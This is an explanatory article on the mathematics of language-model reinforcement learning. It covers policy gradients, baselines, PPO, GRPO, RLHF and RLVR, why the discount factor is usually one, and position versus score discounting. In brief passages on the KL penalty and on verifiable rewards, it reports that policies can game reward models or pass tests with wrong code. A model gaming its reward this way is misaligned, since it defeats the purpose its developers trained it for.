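# Undiscounted sequence-level rewards and critic-free optimisation in language-model reinforcement learning

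## Reinforcement learning on text: the basic parts

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, a person or a program grades the outcome, and the training procedure makes well-graded actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to give higher probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that came next. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with example answers to prompts. Both stages differ from reinforcement learning in that they supply a correct next token at every position.

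Often no such key exists, but a finished answer can still be judged. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives three typical cases: a correctness score for a final answer, a human preference between whole responses, and a pass or fail from a set of software tests. Training is difficult because a single judgement at the end has to change the probabilities of hundreds or thousands of tokens. Most current methods count that judgement at full weight for every token, however early, and many do not train a network to predict it. Both choices have an exact meaning in the standard theory of sequential decisions.

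### Generation as a sequence of decisions

That theory works with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for getting from one state to the next, and rewards. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set it out for text as follows. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the completion, the full text that the model generates in answer. The state before token $t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token:

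$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t .$$

The policy, the rule that picks actions, is the language model. The model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one token from that distribution.

A Markov state must contain everything that affects what happens next. The last token alone is not enough, because many different texts end in the same word but call for different continuations. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a phrase generated as far as "brown", where the state is the whole phrase up to that point.

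The transition rule is trivial. The new state is the old one with the chosen token appended, so the same state and token always lead to the same next state. A robot that pushes a cup cannot be certain where the cup will end up. In plain text generation all the randomness sits in the sampling of tokens. (Tools change this, because a search result or a program's output enters the text from outside.)

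An episode is the stretch of generation that gets one score, here a single completion. It ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or hits a length limit. In the simplest setting the only reward arrives at that moment:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

### Return, value and advantage

The return from token $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

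$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} .$$

With a single final reward, the return simplifies to $G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} R$. Language-model training commonly sets $\gamma = 1$ because the completion is finite and is scored as a whole. Every token then has the same return, $R$.

A return belongs to one sampled completion. The value function averages over all the ways in which the policy might continue from a state, and the action-value function does the same once the next token is fixed:

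$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_t \,\big|\, (s_t, a_t) = (s, a)\big].$$

The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better token $a$ is than the policy's average choice in state $s$.

In a made-up example, a model answers a maths prompt and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half the time it opens with "Let" and works through the steps, and those answers are right 80% of the time. The other half of the time it opens with "The" and states a result straight away, and those answers are right 40% of the time. The value of the prompt alone is 0.6, the model's overall chance of success. Opening with "Let" therefore has an advantage of +0.2, and opening with "The" has an advantage of −0.2. The −0.2 applies even when a completion that opens with "The" is right, because the advantage averages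 over all the ways the model could continue from that opening.

Deterministic appending makes the advantage simpler still. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that $Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ when the next state is certain. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end, every token but the last therefore has

$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is the change in the expected score when that token joins the text. Added up over a whole completion, these changes come to $R - V(x)$, the final reward minus what the policy could expect from the prompt alone.

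A language model can produce too many possible continuations for these averages to be computed exactly, so training methods estimate them, either with a learned network (a critic) or by averaging over sampled completions.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to maximise the expected final reward. For a fixed prompt this is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The obvious obstacle is that $R$ may come from a program that returns 0 or 1, with no slope to follow. But $\theta$ does not appear in $R$. It appears only in the probabilities, and those are smooth. The chain rule gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, hence $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and so

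$$\nabla J = \sum_y R\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This log-derivative step turns a sum over all possible completions into an average that a sample can estimate. The probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

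$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Each term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely in its context, and $R$ scales the step. With a reward of 0 or 1, wrong completions contribute nothing, and every token of a right completion gets the same positive weight, including clumsy or mistaken ones. The gradient estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy for a single sample.

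In an introductory overview of the field, Wolfe describes an alternative, the bandit formulation, which treats the entire completion as one action. With an undiscounted final reward, the two formulations have the same gradient by the product rule above, which may explain why writers switch between them freely.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this rule REINFORCE, an acronym for a product of three factors: a learning rate, the reward $r$ minus a baseline $b$, and the gradient of the log-probability of what the network did. He also worked out an episodic version in which a network acts for $k$ steps and receives a single reward at the end. Each weight changes by the learning rate times $(r - b)$ times the sum of the log-probability gradients over the $k$ steps. When the steps are tokens, this is the language-model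 update above with a baseline subtracted from the reward.

### Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

Suppose a quantity $b(s)$ depends on the state but not on the token that the policy samples there. Its expected contribution to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

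Token probabilities sum to one for any parameter values, so the expected gradient of the sampled token's log-probability is zero. If a baseline $b$ does not depend on the sampled token, subtracting it from the return therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. In the maths prompt example, if a single parameter, the log-odds of opening with "Let", controls the choice of opening, the true gradient is 0.1. An estimate from one completion has a variance of 0.14 without a baseline, and subtracting the prompt's value of 0.6 lowers this to 0.05. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which answers are better, but it raises the variance without a baseline to about 28. With a baseline of 10.6, the variance stays at 0.05.

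Han and Hu point out that the independence condition still allows the baseline for one completion to use the rewards of other completions to the same prompt, because the policy samples them independently. In many current systems, one program generates the text and another updates the model, and the two give slightly different token probabilities. Reweighting the samples corrects this mismatch, but Han and Hu also show that the independence argument can fail once trainers clip the sample weights to keep them in bounds, because adding a constant to the reward can then change the expected gradient.

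*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), a paper on simulated robots, lists quantities that can multiply $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ without changing the expected sum of the products. They are the total reward of the episode, the reward from token $t$ onward, that reward minus a baseline, the action value $Q$, and the advantage $A$. The paper notes that the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. Multiplying by the advantage raises a token's probability exactly when the token is better than average. However, the true advantage is unknown, and a faulty estimate can bias the gradient. Current algorithms differ largely in what they use as the estimate.

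### One training step with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from a model of human preferences. The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) documents in detail. Before any reinforcement learning, the developers showed paid labellers between four and nine completions for a prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a reward model, a language model that outputs one number instead of a distribution over tokens, with the loss

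$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

averaged over pairs, where $y_w$ is the completion that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ squashes its input to lie between 0 and 1. Only differences between scores enter this loss, so the overall level of the scores is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team shifted them until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates a completion for each, and the reward model takes the prompt and completion together and returns $R$. The reference model, a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began, computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. The critic, another language model that outputs a single number, predicts the return at every token position. The software computes an advantage for each token from the rewards and predictions.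 InstructGPT does this with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a weighted sum of changes in the critic's prediction. The software then multiplies each advantage by the gradient of that token's log-probability and updates the policy. A separate regression loss moves the critic's predictions toward the observed returns.

InstructGPT updated its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each batch can move the policy. Each batch held 512 completions, split into eight parts, each used for one update. The full run covered 256,000 completions, or 500 batches. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, and both had 6 billion parameters whether the policy had 1.3 billion or 175 billion.

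The reference model is there for the KL penalty. This subtracts from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of the log-ratio between the policy's probability for the text and the reference model's, and the average of that log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

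InstructGPT's developers added it, with $\beta = 0.02$, to limit overoptimisation, in which the policy finds text that the reward model overrates.

PPO-based training usually applies the penalty token by token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the common recipe, in which each token's reward includes its own share of the penalty and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Rewards before the end are therefore small but not zero, and the return at a token includes the penalties still to come. Other implementations put the penalty directly in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that the plain log-ratio gives an unbiased gradient in the reward but a biased one in the loss. Differentiating the log-ratio directly leaves only $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples by the baseline identity, so the penalty contributes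 nothing to the gradient on average.

### One training step with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant of RLHF that keeps its objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For a maths problem, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. It typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. RLVR therefore doesn't require collecting human comparisons or training a reward model. The rest of the step can stay the same, and *Tulu 3* used PPO.

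A deterministic check also gives the policy fewer flaws to exploit than a learned scorer does. Wolfe considers the risk of such reward hacking much lower under RLVR and credits verifiable rewards with making very large training runs stable. How much lower the risk is depends on the checker, since wrong code can pass tests that cover too few cases.

| Component | What it does | Weights change during the run? | RLHF | RLVR |
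|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates completions | Yes | Required | Required |
| Reward model | Scores a completion | No | Required | Absent |
| Verifier | Checks a completion by rule or test | No weights | Absent | Required |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | No | Usual | Often absent |
| Critic | Predicts the return at each token | Yes | Optional | Optional |

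RLHF with a critic keeps four large networks in memory and trains two of them at once. RLVR can work with only one, the policy. Lambert reports that many codebases for training reasoning models turn off the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic by using the average reward of several completions to the same prompt as the baseline.

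## One final reward and no discounting: what the model is trained to maximise

With a single final reward and a discount factor of one, training maximises the average score of finished answers. If the score comes from a verifier, that average is a success rate. The final reward counts in full at every token position, however long the answer is.

### Every token has the same return

All rewards before the last token are zero, so at $\gamma = 1$

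$$G_t = 0 + \dots + 0 + R = R \qquad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

The first word of a 5,000-token solution therefore has the same return as the last word. The return from the prompt is also $R$, and training maximises its average over prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and completions $y$ from the policy:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big].$$

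In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave this as the objective for a task with a known reward function. When the reward came from a model of human preferences, they subtracted a KL penalty from it.

A verifier returns 1 or 0, and the average of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1. Hence

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\Pr(\text{the verifier accepts } y \mid x)\big].$$

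In the earlier maths example, the model opened with "Let" half the time and had a 60% chance of success. If it learned to open that way three quarters of the time, its success rate would rise to 70%, and so would the objective for that prompt.

The objective gives no credit for partial progress, brevity or difficulty. A proof that fails at its last step scores the same as a blank page, and a right answer in 200 tokens scores the same as one in 20,000. Raising the success rate on a hard problem from 0 to 10% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 90% to 100% on an easy one. Length does matter when generation is capped. Lambert notes that developers commonly set a hard cap, and a completion that reaches it without an answer fails, so the model is trained to succeed within the cap.

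### One action or many

A bandit, in reinforcement learning, is a problem with one choice followed by one reward, like a single pull on a slot machine. If the whole completion is the action, the gradient estimate from one sample is $R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If each token is an action, the estimate multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own return. Since all the returns equal $R$, and the log-probability of a completion is the sum of its token log-probabilities,

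$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The two estimates agree for every sampled completion, so they also agree on average.

Unlike the bandit view, the token view offers a choice of how to estimate the gradient. Replacing $R$ with the action value $Q(s_t, y_t)$ removes the noise from the tokens sampled afterwards. A trainer can also subtract a different baseline at each prefix. In Lambert's code examples, the bandit version copies one advantage across all the tokens of a completion, while the token version uses a critic to compute a separate advantage for each token. Both versions optimise the same $J$, but they differ in how noisy their gradient estimates are and how much they depend on a good critic.

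The identity relies on $\gamma = 1$. When $\gamma < 1$, the usual token weights $\gamma^{T-t} R$ vary with position, so no single number multiplies the gradient of the whole completion.

### Why the discount factor is one

Many classical problems have no end. A machine that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, so two such machines can't be compared by their returns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. A completion always stops, so its return is finite without discounting, and Yang and colleagues give this as the reason why $\gamma$ is commonly 1 for language models. A finite return can still be discounted, though, so this reason allows $\gamma = 1$ but doesn't require it.

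Lambert's reason for not discounting is that the reward scores the whole response. Discounting would give early tokens less weight just because they are early, but a wrong formula in the first line of a solution can ruin it as much as an arithmetic error in the last.

A discount would also make a correct answer worth less the longer it is, because a final reward $R$ after $T$ tokens is worth $\gamma^{T-1} R$ at the prompt. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, explain that $\gamma$ is commonly set to 1 to avoid penalising long completions relative to short ones.

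Discounting shrinks delayed rewards severely even when $\gamma$ is close to one. A factor of 0.99 leaves about 0.00004 of the reward after 1,000 steps, and a factor of 0.999 leaves about the same fraction after 10,000. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, is a useful measure of this effect. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same total as if that many steps counted in full and later ones didn't count at all. The actual decline is gradual, and the weight is about 37% at a delay equal to the effective horizon.

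| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon (tokens) | Weight after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about $10^{-44}$ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | No limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lambert says reasoning models' answers are 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, even a discount factor of 0.9999 would leave the first token with less than a ten-thousandth of the final reward.

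Another reason not to discount is that a learned reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point. At $\gamma = 1$, adding a constant $c$ to every score adds $c$ to every policy's objective, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With a discount, the same shift adds $c\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T-1}]$, which depends on how long the policy's answers are. If the scores average zero, as InstructGPT's did on the labellers' demonstrations, many are negative, and discounting moves a negative score closer to zero as the answer gets longer. A discounted objective would then favour keeping good answers short and padding poor ones.

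### Where the convention comes from

Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer. They set $\gamma = 1$ and left most of PPO's other parameters at their defaults. In two of their tasks, the model wrote a 24-token continuation of a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first token of each continuation would still have received 79% of the final reward.

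A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts. They specify in a footnote that the reward model scores only entire summaries, that the episode ends when the policy produces the end-of-sequence token, and that $\gamma = 1$. The target was a summary of fewer than 48 tokens, so the choice of $\gamma$ still made only a moderate difference. At 48 tokens, a discount factor of 0.99 would have left the first token with 62% of the reward.

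InstructGPT followed the same procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes its environment as a bandit, in which a single response earns a score and ends the episode. The reward immediately follows the only action, so there is no delay to discount. The $\gamma$ in the paper's objective is the weight on an extra term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary pretraining text, not a discount factor. The developers set it to 0 for the models they call "PPO".

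Researchers kept the convention of not discounting when they began training on verifiable rewards, although answers became far longer. Tran and colleagues, who train models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on maths and medical questions, give $\gamma = 1$ as the common setting. GRPO's standard formula has no discount factor. It normalises each completion's reward within the group and gives the result to every token, so anyone who trains with it is using $\gamma = 1$, perhaps without noticing.

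Lambert reports a discount factor of 1.0 in "virtually all RLHF implementations". He thinks that discounting may become relevant again for models that call tools, run code and browse the web, because these actions are distinct decisions with different long-term consequences. His argument against discounting therefore applies to single completions.

The early papers don't report a comparison between a discount factor of 1 and other values in their descriptions of the setup. They used 1 when completions were a few dozen tokens long and the choice mattered little. The case for still using 1 when completions are 10,000 tokens long has to rest on the reasons above and on the experiments that other researchers have since run with lower values.

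### Additivity becomes trivial

Classical theory assumes that the worth of a whole run is the sum of the rewards for each step. This is natural for a delivery robot that is penalised for every metre it travels, but often not for text. Two sentences can each be fine alone but contradict each other, and a joke in the last line may depend on a remark in the first. A strict checker gives 0 to a ten-step proof with one false step, whereas adding 0.1 for each correct step would give 0.9. Adding up fixed scores for each step can't reproduce such judgements.

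A single final reward avoids the problem because the sum has only one term. The last state contains the prompt and the whole completion, so $R$ can be any function of them. The scorer's designers don't have to specify how much each sentence contributed, or assume that its contribution is well defined.

It's always possible to split the score into token rewards afterwards. Take any function $\Phi$ of the text so far that is 0 at the prompt and equals $R$ at the end, and define

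$$r_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Suppose a function assigns a value to the text at each step, starting at 0 before the first token and ending at the final score $R$. If each token's reward is the change it makes to that value, the intermediate values cancel and the rewards add up to $R$. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions. One stays at 0 until the text is finished, which gives the whole score to the last token. Another uses a reward model's score for the unfinished text, which credits each token after the first with the change it makes to that score. All of these functions are consistent with the same final score, so that score alone can't determine how much each token contributed. Choosing a particular split requires some other basis, such as an estimate of how each token changed the chance of success.

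### The Markov property and its price

Text has the Markov property because each state is the full prefix, but this also means that states almost never recur. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than $10^{112}$ continuations of 24 tokens, the length that Ziegler and colleagues used. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even a model with just two sensible tokens to choose from at each step would have about $10^{30}$ possible completions of 100 tokens.

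Prefixes form a tree, in which only one path leads to each state. Two completions that differ in their third word never share a state again, even if they go on to make the same argument. A learner therefore can't reuse what it found out about a state on one route when it arrives by another, as it could in a maze where many routes lead to the same square. This makes a lookup table of state values, the simplest tool of classical reinforcement learning, almost useless. A critic has to generalise from prefixes it has seen to similar ones. Without a critic, the trainer has to estimate a prefix's value by generating several completions from it, and the prompt is the only prefix that all the completions in a group are sure to share.

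### Rewards before the end

The per-token KL penalty in RLHF breaks the pattern of a single final reward. Write the log-ratio of the policy's probability for token $k$ to the reference model's as $\ell_k$. If each token's reward includes its own share of the penalty, the undiscounted return is

$$G_t = R - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T} \ell_k ,$$

which differs from token to token. For example, suppose a completion has 500 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.05, and $\beta$ is 0.02 as in InstructGPT. The return is then $R - 0.5$ at the first token, $R - 0.25$ halfway through and almost exactly $R$ at the end.

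Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. write the penalty differently, as one deduction from the score of the whole answer. At $\gamma = 1$ both versions have the same expected gradient. In the whole-answer version, the return for token $t$ also includes the penalties on tokens $1$ to $t-1$, but those depend only on the prefix, so they act as a baseline and add nothing to the gradient on average. Lambert notes that RLOO, a critic-free method that compares each completion with the others for its prompt, also deducts the penalty once from the final score.

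Either way, the penalty changes what the policy maximises. When a verifier supplies the reward, the model gives up some success rate to stay closer to the text it would have written before training. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty deliberately in their style tasks. Labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so they counted it as part of the task definition. In some runs they also adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, which changed the objective as training went on. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty encourages the policy to explore and deters it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

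Codebases that train on verifiable rewards and switch the penalty off come closer to using a single final reward, though some developers also reward formatting or penalise excessive length. As long as the scorer applies these terms once, to the finished text, they only change the definition of $R$, and every token still has the same return.

### Are scores for whole responses enough?

In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) call the practice of giving intermediate tokens no task reward the zero-reward assumption. Their main result, the trajectory policy gradient theorem, is that this practice doesn't change the expected gradient. They accept that the assumption is implausible as a description of text, because a reader can grasp the core of an answer after four fifths of its words, so the answer's value can't all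 sit in its last token.

They suppose that each token has a true reward $r_t$ that nobody can observe, and that the score for the whole response is the discounted sum of these rewards:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t .$$

For text, the exact gradient of the expected sum is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, Q(s_t, y_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

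where $Q$ is the expected discounted sum of the hidden rewards from token $t$ onward. The proof then uses the baseline identity. The rewards on tokens before $t$ depend only on the prefix, so adding them to the weight on token $t$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Past rewards plus expected future rewards make up the expected score of the whole response, given the text up to and including $y_t$:

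$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid s_t, y_t\big]\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The score of the one completion the policy produced is an unbiased estimate of the inner expectation, and the hidden rewards no longer appear in the expression.

For example, suppose the three tokens of an answer have hidden rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, with no discount. Their true returns are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, but training on the final score uses 1.0 for all three. The excess is 0, 0.2 and 0.7, which is the reward earned before each token. Since the token can't affect that earlier reward, the excess adds nothing to the gradient on average.

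He et al. conclude that PPO, GRPO and similar methods can already learn from token-level information, even though they are given only a score for the whole response. The algebra is sound, but how strongly it supports the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

At $\gamma = 1$, the assumption that scores are sums excludes almost nothing, because the telescoping construction above splits any score into token rewards. The theorem therefore shows little more than that the gradient of the expected score does not depend on how the score is divided among tokens. It does not guarantee that the score is right. If a reward model misses a false claim in the middle of an answer, the gradient will not account for that claim either.

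Other values of $\gamma$ satisfy the theorem only if the response score includes the matching discount, which ordinary scorers don't apply. He et al. also show that if a trainer discounts the token rewards but drops the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ from the gradient, as the usual formula does, each token's weight on the response score is multiplied by $1/\gamma^{t-1}$, which grows along the text. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the thousandth token would count about 23,000 times as much as the first, the opposite of what someone trying to emphasise early steps would expect.

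The theorem also assumes exact quantities and fresh samples. For methods with a critic, it requires the true values, which a trained network only approximates. For GRPO, He and colleagues treat division by the standard deviation of the rewards as a change of learning rate. That holds if one number divides the whole batch, but GRPO computes a separate standard deviation for each prompt, which changes the prompts' relative weights.

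The most serious limit is that an unbiased estimate can still be noisy. In the three-token example, the last token gets a weight of 1.0 when 0.3 would be enough, and the extra 0.7 cancels out only over many samples. In a completion of 10,000 tokens, nearly all of the weight on a given token may reflect what happened elsewhere in the completion. He and colleagues accept this, and expect methods that estimate a value for each prefix to produce smoother gradients than methods that use one baseline per prompt. They predict that a well-trained PPO could outperform GRPO, but report no experiments of their own to test this.

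## What changes when the discount factor is below one

Discounting makes longer correct answers worth less, so it should push a model toward shorter ones, but results have varied widely. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) shortened one model's answers by more than a fifth with no loss of accuracy. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with their lowest discount factor solved fewer maths problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The two teams discounted in different ways and set very different limits on answer length.

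### Discounting the score and discounting by position

With a single final reward $R$ after $T$ tokens, the discounted objective for a prompt is

$$J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T-1} R\big].$$

The quantity $\gamma^{T-1}R$ is just another number computed from the finished text, so the log-derivative step works as before:

$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{T-1} R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

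Every token in the completion gets the same weight, which depends on the completion's length. A trainer can therefore follow this gradient by multiplying the score by $\gamma^{T-1}$ and leaving the rest of the algorithm at $\gamma = 1$. This could be called score discounting.

The textbook formula reaches the same weight by multiplying two factors. Token $t$ has the return $\gamma^{T-t}R$, and an outer factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$ accounts for the token's own distance from the prompt. Most software leaves out the outer factor and uses

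$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{T-t} R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is position discounting. The last token gets the full reward, and earlier tokens get less the further they are from the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, the weights for two right answers are:

| Method | Answer length | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score discounting | 101 tokens | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
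| Score discounting | 201 tokens | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Position discounting | 101 tokens | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Position discounting | 201 tokens | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1 |

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that position discounting is in general not the gradient of the discounted objective, or of any other function. Their counterexample has two steps and one final reward. A wrong first choice ends the episode with nothing, and a right first choice followed by a right second choice earns 1. The parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set the probabilities $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$ of choosing rightly at each step. The expected update is

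$$F_1 = \gamma\, \sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the partial derivatives of a smooth function with respect to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, then $\partial F_1/\partial\theta_2$ would equal $\partial F_2/\partial\theta_1$. The two sides are $\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$ and $\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which are equal only when $\gamma = 1$.

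An update that is not a gradient can still be useful, as in this example, where it raises the probability of both right choices. Something similar would hold for text if every prefix had its own parameters. A prefix occurs at only one position, so leaving out the outer factor would multiply each prefix's part of the true gradient by a positive number, and a small step would still improve the discounted objective.

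But a language model uses the same parameters at every position. Suppose a two-token answer earns 1 point if its first token is A and 0.95 points if its second token is B, and the scorer awards the total at the end. A single parameter sets the probability of A at both positions. Raising it gains more at the first position than it loses at the second, so both the discounted and the undiscounted objectives favour A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, position discounting shrinks the gain at the first position to 0.9, which is less than the 0.95 lost at the second. Training then moves toward always choosing B, which earns 0.95 points, although always choosing A would earn 1.

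Nota and Thomas construct a more extreme example, with rewards at intermediate steps, in which exact updates drive the policy to the lowest possible return, whether or not the return is discounted. They attribute the failure to an update that does not account for how changing the policy changes which states it visits.

They also checked eight algorithms in a popular reinforcement-learning library, including PPO, and found that all eight leave out the outer factor. Only one of the eight original papers mentions this. Their theorem doesn't show that PPO itself fails, because PPO follows the gradient of a substitute objective on a fixed batch of samples. They also don't claim that such methods work badly, and describe the methods' practical success as an open question.

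### Blackwell optimality

Ayoub and colleagues start from the objective and ask which policy would maximise it. The reward is a verifier's 1 or 0, and generation stops after at most $H$ tokens. Let $p$ be a policy's success probability, $L$ the average length of its successful answers, and $\varepsilon = 1 - \gamma$. Wrong answers earn 0 at any length, so only successful ones matter:

$$J_\gamma = p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T-1} \mid \text{success}\big] \approx p\,\big(1 - \varepsilon(L-1)\big).$$

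The error in this approximation is at most $\tfrac12 (H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, any fixed difference in $p$ eventually outweighs the length term. When two policies have the same $p$, the length term determines their ranking.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to one. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every such policy has the highest success probability in its class and, among policies with that probability, the shortest successful answers on average.

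How close $\gamma$ must be to one to preserve the undiscounted ranking depends on the policies being compared. Suppose one policy solves 80% of problems in 400 tokens and another solves 78% in 200. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted return only if $0.8\,\gamma^{399} > 0.78\,\gamma^{199}$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.99987. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the policy with shorter answers has the higher return, 0.64 to 0.54. If the answers took 20,000 and 10,000 tokens instead, the threshold would rise to about 0.9999975.

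The proof that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists assumes a finite set of policies. The ranking of any two policies can change at only finitely many values of $\gamma$, so with finitely many policies there is some value below one after which no ranking changes. Neural networks with continuous parameters define infinitely many policies, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. Ayoub and colleagues therefore consider greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. If length is capped, there are only finitely many greedy policies. They also derive a bound on how close to one $\gamma$ has to be, but the bound gets exponentially closer to one as the number of possible states grows. In ordinary text each prefix is a state, and there are too many prefixes for the bound to be useful in choosing $\gamma$.

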